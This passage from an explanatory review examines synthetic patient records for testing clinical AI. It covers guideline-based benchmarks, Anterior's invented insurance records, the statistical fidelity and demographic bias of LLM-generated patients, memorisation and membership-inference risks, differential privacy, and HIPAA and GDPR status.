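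The judge graded the AI's own plans as adherent in 163 of the 200 cases (81.5%), more than it did for physicians working with the AI's help. This doesn't show that the AI is the better doctor, because physicians write short notes and spread tests over several visits, while a model can easily list every textbook test. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that their scoring penalises omissions more heavily than unnecessary tests. They checked the judge's grades only on AI-written plans, so it is unknown whether it grades physicians' shorter notes as accurately.

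### Gemini in every role

Gemini models extracted the guidance, checked the extraction, generated the synthetic patients and checked them. They were also tested on the cases, advised the physicians, and graded both the models' and the physicians' answers. In the physician study, Gemini expanded shorthand such as "no change" into full plans before grading.

Patient-Zero had a similar problem with GPT-4.1. The risk is smaller here because the verifier can check against a text written by human experts, but it is still substantial where that text needs interpretation. For example, a monograph might recommend a drug "if symptoms persist", and Gemini might tend to read this as two weeks when the editors meant six. The tree, the patient, the model's answer and the grade could then all contain the same mistake, and the model would get full marks for a wrong answer.

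Gemini 3.8 Flash got the highest score when it was also the judge. It is the newest model in the test, so it may simply be the best. Testing models from other companies would show whether Gemini has an advantage, but the paper includes none. Outsiders can't run the comparison because Google's licence from BMJ does not allow it to release the cases. Li and colleagues spread the risk of bias by having 14 models from seven developers write their questions and models from four developers judge the quality of the writing.

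### Adherence and good care

One of the printed examples shows that the grades don't always reflect differences between plans. A 45-year-old woman had signs of an underactive thyroid. Her physician ordered "thyroid studies" but didn't name one of the two essential hormone tests. The AI named both tests but prescribed a full dose of thyroid hormone, normally a lifelong treatment, before any results were back. Both plans got a 3, though most patients would probably prefer the physician's. The physician then added the missing test, rejected the AI's prescription and got a 4.

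The problem is worse for patients with several conditions, because most guidance deals with one disease at a time. Suppose the man with stable atrial fibrillation also had a stomach ulcer that bled last month. His path through the tree leads to an anticoagulant, which could make the ulcer bleed again. If the monograph has a branch for recent bleeding, the pipeline can turn it into a good test case. If it doesn't, the reference answer is still an anticoagulant, and a model that sensibly delays the drug may lose marks.

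The pipeline's safeguards make this hard to fix. The first round of checks removes any advice absent from the monograph, even if it is sound. The judge's instructions also forbid it to override the reference answer's treatment thresholds with outside clinical opinion. These rules keep the ground truth traceable, but they prevent the software from weighing one disease against another.

Monographs do cover some common combinations. In another printed case, a 68-year-old man with knee arthritis takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and the reference answer recommends an anti-inflammatory gel over tablets, which could harm his kidneys. But 354 topics make 62,481 possible pairs, too many for editors to write guidance on each.

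Even for a single disease, a better treatment plan may not lead to a better outcome. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in primary care in which an AI assistant improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days.

Some benchmarks take their answers or their patients from real care instead. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares three guideline benchmarks, of which only LungCURE uses the treating doctor's actual plan as the reference answer. Such a plan can take the whole patient into account, but it also includes the doctor's mistakes. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has 852 standardised scenarios that contain only the facts needed for the decision. It adds a second set built from laboratory records, because standardised cases lack the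 irrelevant findings and incomplete histories of real ones.

### Anterior: from an insurance decision to a stack of documents

American health insurers also use decision trees to decide whether to pay for treatment. In prior authorization, a doctor sends the insurer a patient's records before treatment, and a reviewer compares them with the insurer's policy. Anterior sells AI for this work. According to AI Engineer's *Healthcare AI and clinical workflow automation*, Anterior's software either recommends approval or passes the request to a clinician, and doesn't deny care on its own.

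In the conference talk *Don't be data poor*, Anterior's head of AI, Iravane (2026), explained why the company invents its test records. Most of its contracts forbid it from keeping patient records, even anonymised ones. Real records often exceed 300 pages, and an LLM that writes one in a single pass tends to produce the same few patients repeatedly.

The company therefore reverses the reviewer's task. Its example is a policy for CPAP machines, which keep a sleeping patient's airway open. The software first samples a decision, such as approval, and then a path through the policy that leads to it. An LLM sets the patient's fixed facts, such as sex and date of birth, and writes a history as a list of events and medical visits. After planning which documents each visit would have produced, it writes them in parallel, so another check looks for contradictions between them.

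Finally, the software performs the original review on the finished record and compares the result with the decision it started from. Iravane presents this as a way to get correct labels without paying experts to assign them. But a mismatch can mean that the record is faulty or that the reviewing AI made a mistake. Suppose Anterior's own product did the check, misjudged 50 of 1,000 sound records, and the company discarded those 50. The product would then score 100% on the rest. It's unclear from the talk which system performs the check, or whether a person looks at the mismatches.

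Sampling decisions and paths evenly tests rare situations as often as common ones, but it doesn't reproduce an insurer's workload. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance for older Americans, approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023. An AI's objections would therefore be wrong more often at an insurer than on an evenly balanced test, as with alarms for a rare disease.

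Clinicians can steer the process at any stage, and they often borrow ideas from real cases they have seen. This adds problems that wouldn't be found in a policy document. The records therefore don't come purely from published knowledge, even though no patient's file goes into the software.

About 90% of Anterior's test datasets are now synthetic. In a blind review, clinicians could tell synthetic records from real ones about 60% of the time, according to Iravane, who sees room for improvement. AI Engineer's *Don't be data poor* (2026), a written version of the talk, notes that he gave no sample size or review protocol. If half of the records were real, guessing could plausibly produce 60% over 50 judgments but would be very unlikely to over 500. Anterior also generates its records and runs its tests in plain text, whereas insurers receive many records as scanned faxes with handwriting and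 ticked boxes. Iravane considers this a minor gap because current software converts scans into text well, but a test on clean text can't detect the errors that the conversion introduces.

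## Hip-fracture records compared with real patients

The clinicians' blind review of Anterior's records tested record-level realism. Testing population-level realism requires comparing a whole set of records with real patients. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* (Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Japanese patients who had surgery for a broken hip.

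The researchers started with 23,843 eligible hospital stays from 2025 and dropped 11,713 (49%) because a value was missing. They drew 1,000 of the remaining stays at random and calculated summary statistics for 12 variables, including age, sex, type of fracture, type of operation, days until surgery, amount of rehabilitation and length of stay. Two of the variables are Barthel Index scores at admission and discharge. The index measures how well a person manages daily activities such as eating, dressing and walking, on a scale from 0 to 100.

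GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each received the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the nine numerical variables, and the share of patients in each category for the three categorical variables. They received no individual patient records or correlations. The prompt specified a table of 1,000 patients with clinically plausible relationships between the variables. Because the models received only aggregates, the synthetic records count as knowledge-derived. The database's owner still had to approve sending the aggregates, and summary statistics can sometimes disclose something about individuals.

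### How closely the models followed the statistics

The researchers measured the match by standardised mean difference, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. Real patients had an average Barthel Index of 15.9 at admission, with a standard deviation of 26.6. GPT's patients averaged 4.9, with a standard deviation of 11.7. The calculation is:

gap = 15.9 − 4.9 = 11.0

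spread = √((26.6² + 11.7²) ÷ 2) = 20.5

standardised mean difference = 11.0 ÷ 20.5 = 0.54

At least three-quarters of GPT's synthetic patients scored 0, which means they needed help with everything, while more than half of the real patients scored 5 or higher. GPT's patients also stayed in hospital about eight days longer on average than the real patients.

Across the nine numerical variables, the average difference was 0.164 for GPT, 0.027 for Claude and 0.001 for Gemini. Drawing 1,000 patients at random from a distribution with the right mean would typically produce a difference of about 0.025, so Claude did about as well as random sampling would. Gemini's match is too close for random sampling, which suggests that something adjusted the values to match the targets. Momosaki and colleagues could not see whether the chat services ran code in the background.

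Even Gemini's table had the wrong distribution of admission scores, although their mean and standard deviation were exactly right. The median was 0 instead of 5, and the top quarter of scores started at about 26 instead of 15. The table had too many patients who could do nothing and too many who could do a fair amount.

### The correlations they had to guess

Correlations were a harder test because the models had to supply them from general medical knowledge. A correlation of 1 means two variables always rise together, and 0 means they are unrelated. Momosaki and colleagues calculated all 36 correlations between the nine numerical variables and printed ten of clinical interest in the main text. The table shows four of these ten, then the average error over the ten and over all 36.

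| Correlation | Real | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Barthel Index at admission and at discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Days to rehabilitation and days to surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |
| Age and Barthel Index at discharge | −0.383 | −0.221 | −0.104 | −0.248 |
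| Average error, ten pairs | | 0.134 | 0.272 | 0.114 |
| Average error, all 36 pairs | | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |

The study has no baseline. A simple one would be a program that draws each variable separately, so that all correlations are close to zero. This program's average error on the ten printed pairs would be about 0.273, almost the same as Claude's. The errors for GPT and Gemini were half that or less. Claude's table did contain relationships between variables, but some were missing and others were far too strong.

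The correlations also often had the wrong sign, in 12 of the 36 pairs for GPT and 15 each for Claude and Gemini. Many of the real correlations were close to zero, where a tiny error changes the sign, so this is less serious than it sounds.

Some of the exaggeration may come from writing many patients in a single request. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) had two language models write synthetic survey respondents either one or ten per request. Writing ten at a time raised the error in correlations by 48% to 58% for one model and by 114% to 127% for the other, mostly by making relationships too strong. Hiding the earlier answers reduced this error but made the distributions of single answers less accurate. This would not affect the hip-fracture tables if the services generated them with code.

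Few of the hip-fracture records were implausible on their own. The researchers flagged any record that averaged more than nine units of rehabilitation per day of the stay, the most that Japanese insurance pays for. This caught 24 of Claude's records (2.4%) and none from the other two models or the real patients. In one Claude record, rehabilitation began on or after the day of discharge. Such errors would be expected when the amount of rehabilitation is almost unrelated to the length of stay. GPT produced 44 patients whose pairing of fracture and operation the researchers considered atypical but possible. Claude produced four, and the real sample had none.

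None of the synthetic records had a missing value. The real sample had none either, but only because the researchers had excluded the half of the hospital stays that had incomplete records.

They also trained a simple regression model on each table to predict the Barthel Index at discharge from the other 11 variables, then tested it on the real patients. R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, was 0.167 for the model trained on GPT's table, 0.146 for Gemini's and −0.080 for Claude's. A negative value means predicting the average score for every patient would have been more accurate. Training and testing on different parts of the real data gave an R² of 0.262.

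When the researchers trained a prediction program on one part of Claude's table and tested it on another, R² was 0.634. The patients in the table were far more predictable than real ones, so a developer who evaluated a program on this table alone would have greatly overestimated its accuracy. The researchers added this analysis after planning the study, and each language model produced only one table, so the results are not a reliable ranking of the three models.

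### What averages leave out

An earlier study shows how comparing one variable at a time can miss such problems. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to generate data for 6,166 surgical patients and compared these synthetic patients with the same number of real ones from VitalDB, an open database from a hospital in Seoul. They first gave the model only a description of 13 variables and later repeated the request with summary statistics.

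Barr and colleagues call the records GPT-4o wrote without being given statistics realistic, but half of these patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the real ones, and half needed a blood transfusion, compared with 5%. Weights ranged from 45 to 149 kg and averaged 97 kg, the midpoint of that range. Height and age also averaged the midpoints of their ranges. GPT-4o seems to have spread these values evenly between a minimum and a maximum.

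With the statistics, 12 of the 13 variables did not differ significantly from the real data, though one of the 12 is the case number, which counts from 1 to 6,166. The variable that did differ was body mass index (BMI), which GPT-4o calculated from each patient's height and weight. The average BMIs were close, at 23.6 and 23.3, but the published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.2 in the synthetic patients and 3.6 in the real ones.

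Drawing height and weight independently would give BMI a standard deviation of about 5.1, so GPT-4o apparently made tall patients no heavier than short ones. If BMI is normally distributed, about 11% of the synthetic patients would have a BMI above 30, compared with 3% of the real ones. That difference would matter to an anaesthetist, and the researchers saw a sign of it only because BMI depends on how height and weight vary together. They did not compare any other relationships between variables.

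Checking every pair of variables is not enough either. Here are two made-up sets of four patients:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | Old and frail | Old, frail and anaemic |
| Patient 2 | Old and anaemic | Old |
| Patient 3 | Frail and anaemic | Frail |
| Patient 4 | None of these | Anaemic |

Each set has two old patients, two frail ones and two anaemic ones. Any two of these traits occur together in exactly one patient, so the averages and correlations are the same in both sets. But only Set B has a patient with all three traits, who is the most likely to do badly after a hip operation. A system that mishandles only such patients would get everyone in Set A right.

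Koul and colleagues call preserving such combinations "intersectional fidelity". They warn that a program trained on synthetic data that lack it may underestimate the risk for the most vulnerable patients, for example where obesity and poverty together make diabetes worse.

The number of combinations grows quickly, from eight with three yes-or-no variables to more than a million with twenty. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) tested how well commercial language models, mainly OpenAI's o1, perform as the number of combinations grows. The real data came from eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions at many US hospitals. The simplest method gave the model an example file of real data, so its output was not knowledge-derived.

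For each test, Lin and colleagues used a language model to generate 1,000 synthetic patient records, trained a program on them to predict death in intensive care, and tested it on real patients. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the program assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 with five variables per patient, 0.81 with ten, 0.69 with fifteen, and 0.53 with twenty. The researchers had added the variables in order of importance, so the program trained on twenty still had the five most important ones. The language model probably reproduced their relationship to survival less accurately when it had to generate more variables.

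With all 83 variables, four ways of prompting gave AUCs between 0.48 and 0.62. One of them, generating patients separately by race and sex, roughly halved the average distance between the synthetic and real distributions compared with the simplest prompt, but the AUC fell from 0.54 to 0.51. The model reproduced the proportion of women almost perfectly but did badly on bilirubin and creatinine, which are blood tests of the liver and kidneys.

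More records did help when there were few variables. With ten variables, increasing the number of patients from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.92. Lin and colleagues conclude that the records generalise poorly across hospitals. However, their results pool all the hospitals, so they show that the records match the combined data poorly but don't show how well the records would work at any one hospital.

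### Sex and race in generated patients

Language models tend to write the same kind of patient repeatedly unless someone supplies the proportions. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 short cases for each of 18 diseases in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black people and in women, 966 of the 1,000 patients were Black and 810 were Black women. Asking the model to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference, and asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease.

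Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeated this on a larger scale with seven open models from the Qwen, Llama 2 and Yi families. Each model wrote 1,000 records for each of 20 diseases, 140,000 in all, and the researchers compared the patients with published US figures. The table shows the percentage of women in the records from the largest model of each family:

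| Disease | Real patients | Qwen-14B | Llama2-13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74.1% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Major depression | 63.3% | 98.5% | 84.8% | 44.3% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 49.0% | 1.1% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| High blood pressure | 47.8% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Colon cancer | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

In most cases the models exaggerated even small majorities until they included nearly every patient. Because each request is for one patient, a model that always picks the more typical sex produces almost only men for a disease in which 52% of patients are men, even though no single record is wrong.

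The errors for race were less consistent. Black patients made up 95.6% of Yi-34B's HIV cases, compared with about 42% of real US cases, and white patients made up 98.8% of Llama2-13B's rheumatoid arthritis cases, compared with about 54% of real ones. All seven models underrepresented Hispanic patients, by an average of 12 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models write better records but are more biased. The evidence for this is weak. Their quality score measures only whether a record states the patient's sex and race, no clinician reviewed the records, and the trend in sex bias was not statistically significant. They also include records with no stated sex in the totals, which makes the smallest model, Qwen-1.8B, seem to write too few records of women with lupus (77.2%, against 89.3% among real patients). The model left out the patient's sex in 15.3% of its lupus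 records, and women make up 91% of the rest, which is nearly right.

Newer models did no better in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* by Docking, Li and colleagues (2026). They tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that work through a problem before they answer. Using the method applied earlier to GPT-4, they counted the diseases for which the share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points. The count was 14 of 18 for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote in its reasoning that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group and chose the patient accordingly, without using any figures. This supports the explanation that the models write a typical patient instead of drawing one from a population.

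Instructions alone don't correct a skewed racial mix. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, told five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to follow the US racial distribution for each of ten diseases. The patients written by all five models deviated significantly from that distribution for every disease. A model that writes one patient per request has no count of the patients of each race it has already written.

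The hip-fracture models each wrote all their patients in one table and had the real proportions to work from. Their shares of women were all within 1.2 percentage points of the real 78.4%. Using code to pick each patient's sex and ethnicity at random first, as Patient-Zero does, also works for records written one at a time, but the developer still has to find the right frequencies.

### When a test needs a realistic population

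To estimate how often a system will be wrong in practice, a tester needs records with the right mix of patients, or a way to correct for the wrong mix. If a system chose the right treatment for 90% of men with colon cancer and 70% of women, it would be right for about 81% of patients in the real mix. On Qwen-14B's 1,000 colon cancer records, which include no women, it would score 90%, and the test would not show that it fails women more often. Yi-34B's set has 29 women, so the estimate of its accuracy for women would have a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points.

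For this purpose, the set can have different proportions from the population. A tester could write records for 500 men and 500 women, score each group separately and weight the results by the real proportions, which again gives 81%. With 500 women, the margin of error shrinks to about 4 points. This works only if someone knows the real proportions. For a system that fails patients who are old, frail and anaemic at once, the tester would need to know how many patients are all three, which a table of averages doesn't show.

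Other tests don't depend on the population. To find out whether a system recommends an immediate shock for unstable atrial fibrillation, a tester needs only a few medically sound charts of patients with the condition, however rare it is.

Some tests of fairness work this way too. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 19 cases repeatedly, changing only the patient's race or sex. In seven cases, this significantly affected how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In a case of glandular fever, it ranked the correct diagnosis first for every white man but for only 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Xing and Gouliev ran a similar test by race on ten cases and found no significant differences for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, but eight for Grok 3.

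Changing one word in a chart isolates the effect of that word but leaves the symptoms the same. If women with a disease tend to have different symptoms from men, relabelling a man's chart as a woman's will not test whether the system recognises women's symptoms.

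## What privacy risk remains without real records

How well synthetic records protect real patients' privacy depends on what goes into the generator. The risk is clearest when the generator is a model trained on real charts, because it may retain parts of them.

### How a generator can expose a patient

Many newer generators treat a patient's history as a sequence of events and learn to predict each event from the earlier ones, much as an LLM predicts the next word. They can memorise details of a particular training record and reproduce them. Suppose the only lighthouse keeper in a hospital's data has a rare blood disease. If a generator has memorised his record and starts a new history with that job, it may continue with his actual illness and dates.

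In a membership inference attack, someone who already knows a few things about a person tries to find out whether that person's record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) explains that if developers trained a model on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who finds out that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

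In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about a patient, such as age and medicines, and uses the synthetic data to work out another, such as HIV status. This is harder to measure because a correct guess may not depend on the patient's record. For example, anyone can infer diabetes from an insulin prescription. For this reason, *Should we synthesize more than we need* measures only membership inference.

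Researchers can tell memorisation from ordinary medical knowledge by planting "canaries", made-up details that a model could learn only from one record. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), three of five planted sets of personal details appeared in the synthetic notes when the generator had no special protection. Each set was in the training data 100 times, far more often than most real details would be.

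Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, used a simpler canary. They randomly labelled each of 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients A or B and deliberately trained a small generator on them for far too long. Given a patient's history, the model assigned the right label an average probability of about 98% for the training patients and 50% for 28,560 others. When given enough of the preceding events, it also reproduced stretches of the training patients' histories almost perfectly. This shows that the method detects heavy memorisation, but not how much a properly trained generator would memorise.

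Stibbe and colleagues also compared developers' privacy tests of four well-known generators, including HALO. The developers all reported membership inference, but they used different measures of closeness and different scores, so the results cannot show which generator is safest. The published scores are also averages. An attack that does no better than guessing on 9,990 patients but identifies ten with certainty has an overall accuracy of 50.05%, which looks harmless. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found that averages can severely understate the risk to individuals in medical AI models, and that attacks succeeded more often against patients from underrepresented groups.

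### What an appointment reminder can reveal

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured leakage according to what an attacker might plausibly know. They further trained an open LLM on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, then had it write notes about particular patients. The model is therefore a data-derived generator, though they built it to study leakage, not to produce test records.

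An LLM judge checked whether the generated notes disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV or an abortion. The researchers repeated the test with similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, to see how much the model could infer from the prompt alone. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column is calculated from the differences they published.

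| What the attacker knows | Training patients | Similar patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus some medicines | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The details in the last row could come from an appointment reminder. They include nothing about the patient's health, yet 95.9% of the notes generated from them contained text copied from the patient's real notes. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

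The setup made leakage likely because the notes still contained names, every training patient had at least one of the sensitive diagnoses, and the model was trained on the notes three times. Some of the copying was also harmless. In the notes generated from appointment details, 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as a list of symptoms the patient doesn't have.

Other generators have leaked much less. In *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, membership attacks had AUCs between 0.496 and 0.502, no better than guessing. *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research* reports that simulated attacks linked records to a patient 0.5% of the time and singled out a patient at most 5% of the time. Part of the difference may be that an attacker can do less with a table of synthetic patients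 than with a model that will continue any note the attacker starts. But these results are averages too, and many developers don't publish any. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data* found that only 19 of the studies it reviewed (53%) addressed privacy.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much a generator's output can reveal about whether it used a particular patient's record. A generator M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one patient's record, and for any set of outputs S,

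P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outputs that break the limit. Developers usually get this guarantee by capping each record's influence on training and adding random noise.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that her neighbour's record was in the data. Any output is at most e, or 2.718, times as likely with the record as without it. Seeing the output can therefore raise her odds from 1:1 to at most 2.718:1, a probability of 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73%. The table gives the limit for other values, and for an observer who initially thinks the chance is only 1%.

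| ε | Most that 50% can become | Most that 1% can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

Developers also have to decide what counts as one record. The patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had about 14 notes each. If a developer protects each note separately with an ε of 1, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes weakens to an ε of 14, which is almost no guarantee. Treating all of a patient's notes as one record avoids this but requires more noise.

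The formula covers the worst possible attack, and protection in practice can be much stronger. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, used Synthea patients as stand-ins for real ones. They took 5,000 records and added 100 patients who each took a drug with a made-up name, such as Mabsartinib. Some appeared once and others up to 64 times. They then trained two open LLMs on the records and measured how readily the models produced the drug names.

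Models trained in the ordinary way leaked a lot of patient information. Removing names and addresses first helped little, because drug names aren't identifiers and so stayed in the records. Training with differential privacy at an ε of 8 protected even the patients who appeared 64 times, although the formal limit on leakage is meaningless for them. But these models were worse than most of the others at predicting the contents of new medical records.

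Zhao and colleagues found a better balance by having GPT-5.5 rewrite each record before training, replacing unusual details with plausible ones. This method has no formal privacy guarantee, and it can make the record medically wrong. In their example, the rewrite replaces Mabsartinib with imatinib, a cancer drug, in the record of a patient whose only problems are high blood pressure and tooth decay. Rewriting also removes rare details, which testers often most want to keep.

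*Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research* measures how much usefulness is lost when a generator offers a formal privacy guarantee. On one group of research participants, the generator TableDiffusion, with an ε of 1, scored 0.973 for privacy and 0.310 for usefulness. Synthpop, which offers no formal guarantee, scored 0.759 and 0.770. However, on a second group, TableDiffusion was still among the least useful generators at an ε of 100, which provides practically no formal protection. Some of the loss must therefore come from the generator itself rather than the noise added for privacy.

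### Testing the claim of zero risk

Lai and colleagues claim "zero privacy risk" for Patient-Zero because its design takes in no real records and so cannot reproduce them. Their measures of data quality cover language, variety and clinical validity, but not leakage. The design removes the largest risk, but information about real patients can still enter by other routes.

A language model used to write synthetic records can reproduce real patient information from its own training text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* tested for this by giving models short passages from MIMIC-III to continue. Llama 2, a general model, reproduced 0.10% of the text that followed, measured in runs of 30 tokens. Me-LLaMA, which was trained further on clinical notes, reproduced 15.32%. The Me-LLaMA model was almost twice as large, and larger models memorise more, but size alone is unlikely to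 explain a 150-fold difference. In the same study, models trained on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale reproduced 3,192 names, dates and other identifiers. Reviewers also checked a sample of 200 outputs and found other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships, in 98 of them.

These results suggest that a general model writing from an encyclopedia entry will rarely reproduce a hospital chart. Some risk remains because Patient-Zero relies on commercial models such as GPT-5, whose training data outsiders can't search. That data could include charts posted online or patients' accounts of their illnesses.

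The training data probably also includes published case reports, in which doctors describe unusual patients. The general models in the memorisation study reproduced less than 0.2% of full-text medical articles, but a report of a very rare disease might be one of only a few texts about it. If a developer asks for a patient with stump appendicitis, the model may borrow from a published case. The facts are already public, so the harm is usually small, but a synthetic chart could bring them to new readers without the consent that covered the original article.

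Developers can also expose real patient data by including it in the prompt. Rao and colleagues found that 12 of the 59 studies they reviewed gave the language model worked examples. These don't have to come from real patients, but one group used a patient's account of suicidal thoughts. Forty of the studies used closed models through an outside company's interface, so any real patient text in their prompts left the institution.

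van Velzen and colleagues removed identifying details before they used real notes as templates. This reduces the risk, but the remaining story can still point to one person. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift.

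Statistics carry less risk, but those about small groups can reveal information about individuals. Suppose a clinic reports that 7 of its 40 patients had HIV in May and 6 of 39 in June. Anyone who knows which patient left can infer that she has HIV. Minimums and maximums, like those in the hip-fracture prompt, are also single patients' values. Most knowledge-derived generators use national frequencies, which cover far too many people to pose this risk.

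Finally, real records can enter a project as a comparison for the synthetic ones. Lai and colleagues used MIMIC-IV under its data use agreement and state that no comparison record served as a starting point for generation. Their list of sources is confusing on this point because it includes CMA, a Chinese collection, both as medical knowledge for generation and as de-identified real records for comparison. These may be different parts of CMA, but if the part used for generation described individual patients, Patient-Zero would not be free of real cases.

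### Telling a coincidence from a leak

An invented patient can match a real one by chance. Suppose a city has 10,000 cases of appendicitis a year, 1% of them are in women aged 24, and 8% of those women have asthma. About eight real women would match Mei Tan, the invented patient from the Patient-Zero example, in age, sex, illness and asthma. Her chart reveals nothing about them, because it would be the same if none of them had ever gone to hospital.

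In *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), nine synthetic records exactly matched real people's records. The researchers had not used any of those nine people's records to generate the data, and no synthetic record matched any of the 9,000 training records. The matches were therefore coincidences, but a developer who had compared the synthetic records only with the real population might have reported them as leaks.

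Copying is harder to identify in text. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that LLMs can produce nearly word-for-word matches to text they never saw in training. Doctors often use the same phrases, so a sentence such as "abdomen soft, no tenderness" is no evidence of copying. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend comparing the output with the training data, which outsiders can't do when the model is closed.

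A developer of knowledge-derived records can still search published case reports for long matching passages and have someone examine records with very unusual combinations of details. A match on a rare disease, an odd occupation and the exact dates of three operations is much more suspicious than a match on age and diagnosis. Finding no match wouldn't prove that nothing had leaked, since the original might never have been published.

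### Where synthetic records stand in law

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe its two de-identification methods. Under Safe Harbor, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small.

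A record that a model writes purely from textbooks should fall outside these rules because it isn't information about any patient. The status of records derived from real data is less clear. If a developer audits the generator and finds that it reproduces real patients' details, the developer may no longer be able to rely on Safe Harbor, but it is uncertain how Safe Harbor's actual-knowledge condition applies to leakage from a model.

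The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person and sets stricter conditions for health data. Only anonymous data fall outside it. Ford and colleagues explain that removing names while keeping a patient's dated history generally produces pseudonymised data, which remain personal data in the EU and the UK. A hospital therefore needs a lawful basis to train a generator on such histories, even if the synthetic records turn out to be anonymous.

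Two recent European decisions affect when data count as personal. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, stated that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To call it anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data is insignificant. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

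Neither decision gives developers a numerical target. The EU's AI Act also sets no threshold for memorisation or membership inference, according to Tonekaboni and colleagues. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* cites a disclosure risk below 9%, the threshold Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency have suggested for certain uses. A 9% risk is about the chance of picking the right person at random from eleven people whose records look alike. But a threshold is only useful with an agreed way to measure the risk, and *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* finds no robust method of certifying that a synthetic dataset is anonymous. It calls the status of such data "legally ambiguous" under both HIPAA and the GDPR.

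Knowledge-derived records avoid most of this uncertainty, but calling them synthetic does not exempt them from the GDPR. A record that reproduced an identifiable person's medical history would contain personal data, however the developer had made it.

### Real charts return at the checking stage

A developer who uses no patient data also has no direct evidence of what real charts look like. Textbooks don't show how often a test result is missing, which abbreviations a ward uses, or how often two doctors contradict each other. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) treats synthetic notes as a way to reduce risk and do early validation, not as a substitute for validation on real documents.

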